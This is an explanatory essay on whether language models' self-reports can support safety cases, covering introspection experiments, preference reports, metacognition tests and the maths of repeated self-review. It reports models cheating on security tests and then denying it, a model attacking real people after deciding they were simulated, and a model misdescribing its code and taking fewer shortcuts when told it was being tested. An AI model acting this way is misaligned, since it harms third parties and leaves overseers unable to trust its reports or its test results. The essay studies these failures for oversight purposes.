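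One way to test whether a model's internal state causes its report is to change the state and see whether the report changes. In a concept-injection experiment, researchers find the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread", add it to the model's activations, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that some Claude models could sometimes detect the injection and name the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment with 500 concepts on open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B.

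Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a stricter version of the concept-injection test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected the concept only while the model processed an earlier, fixed exchange, and stopped injecting it before they asked the model about it, so the model couldn't infer the injection from its own strange output or from an ongoing disturbance.

The table shows how often each model reported an injection when there was one (hits) and when there was none (false alarms). The last two columns apply Bayes' rule, starting from a 50% chance of an injection.

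| Model and condition | Hits | False alarms | Chance of injection after "yes" | Chance of injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before it was trained as an assistant | 40–42% | 42% | 49% | 51% |
| Gemma, ordinary assistant version | 10.8% | 0% | near 100% | 47% |
| Gemma, with its learned tendency to refuse suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |
| Qwen, question alone | 0.3% | 0.2% | about 60% | 50% |
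| Qwen, after reading a document on how introspection could work | 39.9% | 0.8% | 98% | 38% |

The pattern is similar for Qwen, although its rates are average probabilities of the word "yes" rather than counts of answers. In the ordinary version of Gemma, a "yes" is strong evidence of an injection. But a safety case usually needs to rely on a "no", which lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 47%.

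There is good evidence that the injected state causes Gemma's reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the reports to two groups of internal features. One group produces "no" by default, and the other responds to disturbances and suppresses that "no". The ability to detect injected states appeared only after training that compares better responses with worse ones. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, the hit rate was 11.5 points below the false-alarm rate before this training and 9.8 points above it afterward.

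The wording of the prompt strongly affects the results, in ways nobody could have predicted without testing each prompt on each model. When the researchers asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, Gemma had fewer hits and more false alarms. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their document on introspection helped Qwen but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, when guessing would have given 50%. Qwen reached its highest accuracy, 84%, with a vaguely worded question that followed a page of meaningless filler text.

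Injection also affected some answers unrelated to introspection. It moved Qwen's answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, compared with up to 39.1 points for questions about the injection. Part of the effect may therefore be general uncertainty. But uncertainty can't explain how Qwen picked the right concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, though it never identified "cats" or "bread".

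These experiments don't closely resemble the case of the hospital's software. An injected concept is a large disturbance from outside, which may be why a model can detect it. A coding mistake comes from the model's ordinary processing, so the model may be unable to distinguish it from a correct line of code.

### Reports about learned preferences

Atkinson and colleagues studied something closer to a model's own aims. They invented characters with random preferences over five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might weigh noise and price when he chooses a washing machine. If z_i is the value of attribute *i*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and p_i is the weight he gives it, his score for a machine is

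U = Σ_i p_i · z_i

The training data contained only pairs of objects and which one the character preferred. The researchers then asked the model for the weights in a separate conversation, so it couldn't infer them from its earlier choices. It also couldn't guess them from common sense, because they were random.

Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices already followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices implied. Later in training the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything. A model can thus act on a preference well before it can describe it accurately. Versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

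The researchers also used these two stages to test for grounding without reading the report. They trained small additions to the early and late versions of the model, one pair for each new character, and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the later one reported accurately. They measured how much each part of an addition contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average cosine similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). This suggests that models that report accurately use some of the same machinery for choosing and reporting.

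However, all the accurate reporters came from the later version and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so the score could partly reflect some other difference between the two. Before citing the score, a developer would want evidence that it works on models with separate training histories and on preferences more complex than five weights.

### Confidence inferred from choices

Another approach looks at what a model does when its confidence matters, rather than at what it reports. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had 17 models play two games. In the Delegate Game, a model learns how often a simulated teammate is right, then either answers each new question itself or hands it over. The team scores best if the model hands over the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman knew from an earlier round which questions those were, and the model gained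 nothing by sounding confident.

The models used some internal signal of confidence when deciding whether to delegate. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, the strongest partial correlations between that signal and the decision were about 0.3 to 0.5, which means the signal accounted for about 9% to 25% of the remaining variation in those cases. Models also relied heavily on the visible signs, sometimes instead of the signal, and some had apparently learned in training to avoid delegating. More recent models did better.

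The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing the answer, and asked for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model had to work out what it would have said. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this on both sets of questions in a way that no simpler strategy could explain. They weren't the models that did best at delegating, so judging confidence and predicting answers seem to be separate skills. A developer therefore can't treat evidence of one as proof of the other.

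### Whether the model reports what it finds

Information can reach the last stages of processing and still not appear in the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a "yes" with a probability near 100% a few layers before the end of Qwen, but the final two or three layers sharply reduced that probability. Assistant training often teaches models to deny having internal states, and this habit may suppress true reports along with false ones. Nothing suggests that Qwen was concealing anything.

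The more worrying evidence concerns conduct. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AISI test in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find a hidden "flag" in security tasks without breaking set rules. Each model did 475 runs, and the share with cheating ranged from 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4). When AISI asked the models afterwards, they acknowledged the cheating less than half the time.

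A model's denial that it cheated can be weak evidence even if the model never confesses falsely. Suppose such a model cheats in 10% of runs and admits half of the cheating. Of 1,000 runs, 950 end in a denial, and the model cheated in 50 of those. A denial therefore lowers the chance of cheating only from 10% to 5.3%. An admission would prove that the model cheated, since we assumed no false confessions.

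These denials may not be lies. CyberScoop quotes AISI's observation that the models "often did not reason about it in their chain-of-thought". A model may not have noticed that it broke a rule, or may have read the rule differently. Training a model to disclose what it knows won't help if it doesn't know it broke a rule, so these denials would need a different remedy from lies.

An honest answer can also be a poor guide to behavior. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even when, asked directly about the same situation, it answered that attacking would harm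 real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A safety case that relied on those answers to predict the model's behavior would have been wrong.

False reports can also mislead the people who check them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on coding tasks that allowed a shortcut. An automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating. After skimming Fable's descriptions of its solutions, peralice at first thought the grader had a bug. But the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. peralice calls the work very tentative, but the episode shows why a reviewer should check a model's report against the work itself before relying on it.

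### From tests to deployment

A model that reports its faults reliably in tests may not do so in use, because it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. A developer who ran only the labeled version would have underestimated the rate almost fivefold. Nobody seems to have measured whether the honesty of Fable 5.2's self-reports shifts in the same way.

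Companies have begun to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested matters. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In 43% of transcripts from an automated behavior audit, evidence from inside the model linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

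A model's belief that it is being tested could make its behavior better or worse. Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts when told it was being tested, so its test results could look too good. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, so believing it was in a test may have made it behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that can wrongly conclude that real people are simulated could do so in deployment too.

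A partial remedy is to measure a model's behavior and its evaluation awareness in the same study. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and tested whether they sabotaged safety research and whether they could tell evaluation from deployment. Another remedy is to suppress evaluation awareness by steering the model's activations and then observe how it behaves, as Barez and colleagues describe researchers doing with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a model able to detect injected patterns might also detect the steering. Better introspection could therefore make this kind of test less trustworthy.

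### Ten endorsements

A developer who finds a single self-review unconvincing may be tempted to ask for ten. Earlier, Gemma's endorsement of a trivia answer had a likelihood ratio of 1.44, and 75.5% of its answers were right before the check. If ten endorsements were independent, the odds would become

3.08 × 1.44¹⁰ = 3.08 × 38.3 = 118

which is a probability of about 99%. Nothing has happened except that the model has approved the same answer ten times.

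Gemma gets 245 of 1,000 answers wrong and approves 68% of those, or about 167. If it approves a wrong answer because it has learned something false, it will probably approve it again. In the extreme case, where every review repeats the first verdict, all 167 remain and the probability that an approved answer is correct stays at 82%. Treating the reviews as independent would understate the number of remaining errors, because it assumes that each new review rejects 32% of the wrong answers still left. After ten reviews, only 245 × 0.68¹⁰, or about 5, would remain.

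The correct calculation uses a new likelihood ratio for each review, given all the verdicts before it. For the second review this is

P(second endorsement | right, first endorsement) / P(second endorsement | wrong, first endorsement)

If the second verdict always matches the first, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the second review adds nothing.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose 60% of Gemma's wrong answers come from misconceptions that it always endorses, and the other 40% are slips that it endorses in one review out of five. It would then endorse 68% of its wrong answers (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), which matches the observed rate. Suppose also that it always gives the same verdict on a right answer. Ten reviews would catch nearly all the slips but none of the misconceptions, leaving 147 wrong answers among 887 endorsed ones. The probability that an endorsed answer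 is right would be 83%, barely above the 82% after one review.

A developer can measure how much the reviews depend on each other by running two of them on answers already labeled right or wrong. If the reviews were independent, 46% of the wrong answers would pass both, compared with 68% if they were identical. Changing the prompt or starting a fresh conversation may reduce the dependence a little, but the models that Jin and colleagues tested on medical images often repeated a mistake even when they couldn't see their earlier answer. Models also tend to judge text more favorably when it appears as their own, which is a further problem for reviews in the same conversation.

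### What self-reports are good for

A model's admission of a fault can be strong evidence, even though a clean report is weak evidence. When Gemma rejected its own trivia answer, the odds that the answer was right fell by a factor of 16. When the terminal agents studied by Luo and colleagues reported a fault in their work, the work was wrong 93% of the time. A developer who ignored such reports because models are unreliable would be discarding good evidence. Training can also make these reports more common. Barez and colleagues cite experiments, including OpenAI's work on confessions, in which trained models disclosed hidden objectives with high accuracy.

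Self-reports are also easy to get, because anyone can ask a follow-up question in an ordinary chat, without special tools or access to the model's parameters. Barez and colleagues recommend them for suggesting hypotheses and for quickly picking out what deserves a closer look. For example, Gemma rejected about 93 of its 1,000 trivia answers, and 78 of those were wrong. A reviewer who checked 93 answers at random would expect to find only about 23 mistakes. Gemma's rejections miss the other 167 mistakes, so the reviewer still has to check a sample of the answers it endorsed.

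Admissions are likely to stay useful only if the developer keeps them from affecting the reward for the work, as the training on confessions did.

### When a developer could cite a self-report

The evidence has to come from labeled tests on the same task, with the same model version and the same prompt. Llama's reversal shows the risk of borrowing a prompt that worked on another model. A result from one release also may not hold for the next. In peralice's experiment, announcing the test cut the shortcut rate of Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

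The tests also need enough faults. If a model fails to report a share *m* of its faults, the chance that a test with *n* independent faults reveals no such failure is

(1 − m)^n

For m = 1%, this falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. To show that the model misses fewer than one fault in a hundred, a developer therefore needs about 300 faulty changes, and the model must report every one. The faults should resemble those the model makes naturally, since planted errors may be easier to find.

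A developer should report discrimination, meaning how well the model's confidence separates sound work from faulty work, alongside calibration. If 99.5% of the hospital's changes are sound, a model that states 99.5% confidence in every one would look excellent in a safety case but would never help anyone find a faulty change. Separate rates for how often the model gives each verdict on faulty work and on sound work are more useful than a single accuracy figure. The developer should also check whether these rates change when the model has reason to think it is being tested, and should count several reviews as one unless a test has shown how much the later ones add.

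Finally, something other than the model has to corroborate the report. For software, developers can run the code or have people inspect a random sample of the changes the model approved. For a report about reasoning, Barez and colleagues propose intervening on the model. If the model reports that a piece of information drove its decision, altering that information inside the model should alter the decision. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so a developer can't assume that a monitor will catch whatever a self-report leaves out.

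Suppose the hospital's developer meets all these conditions. Of 2,000 labeled changes, 100 are faulty. The model flags 60 of them, along with 38 of the 1,900 sound ones, and people examine everything it flags. Of the 1,902 unflagged changes, 40 are faulty, which is a rate of 2.1%, down from 5%. The developer could fairly cite this improvement. But even if only one in ten of those faults would lose an appointment, the rate of such faults would still be about twice the one in a thousand claimed in the safety case, and other safeguards would have to bring it down.
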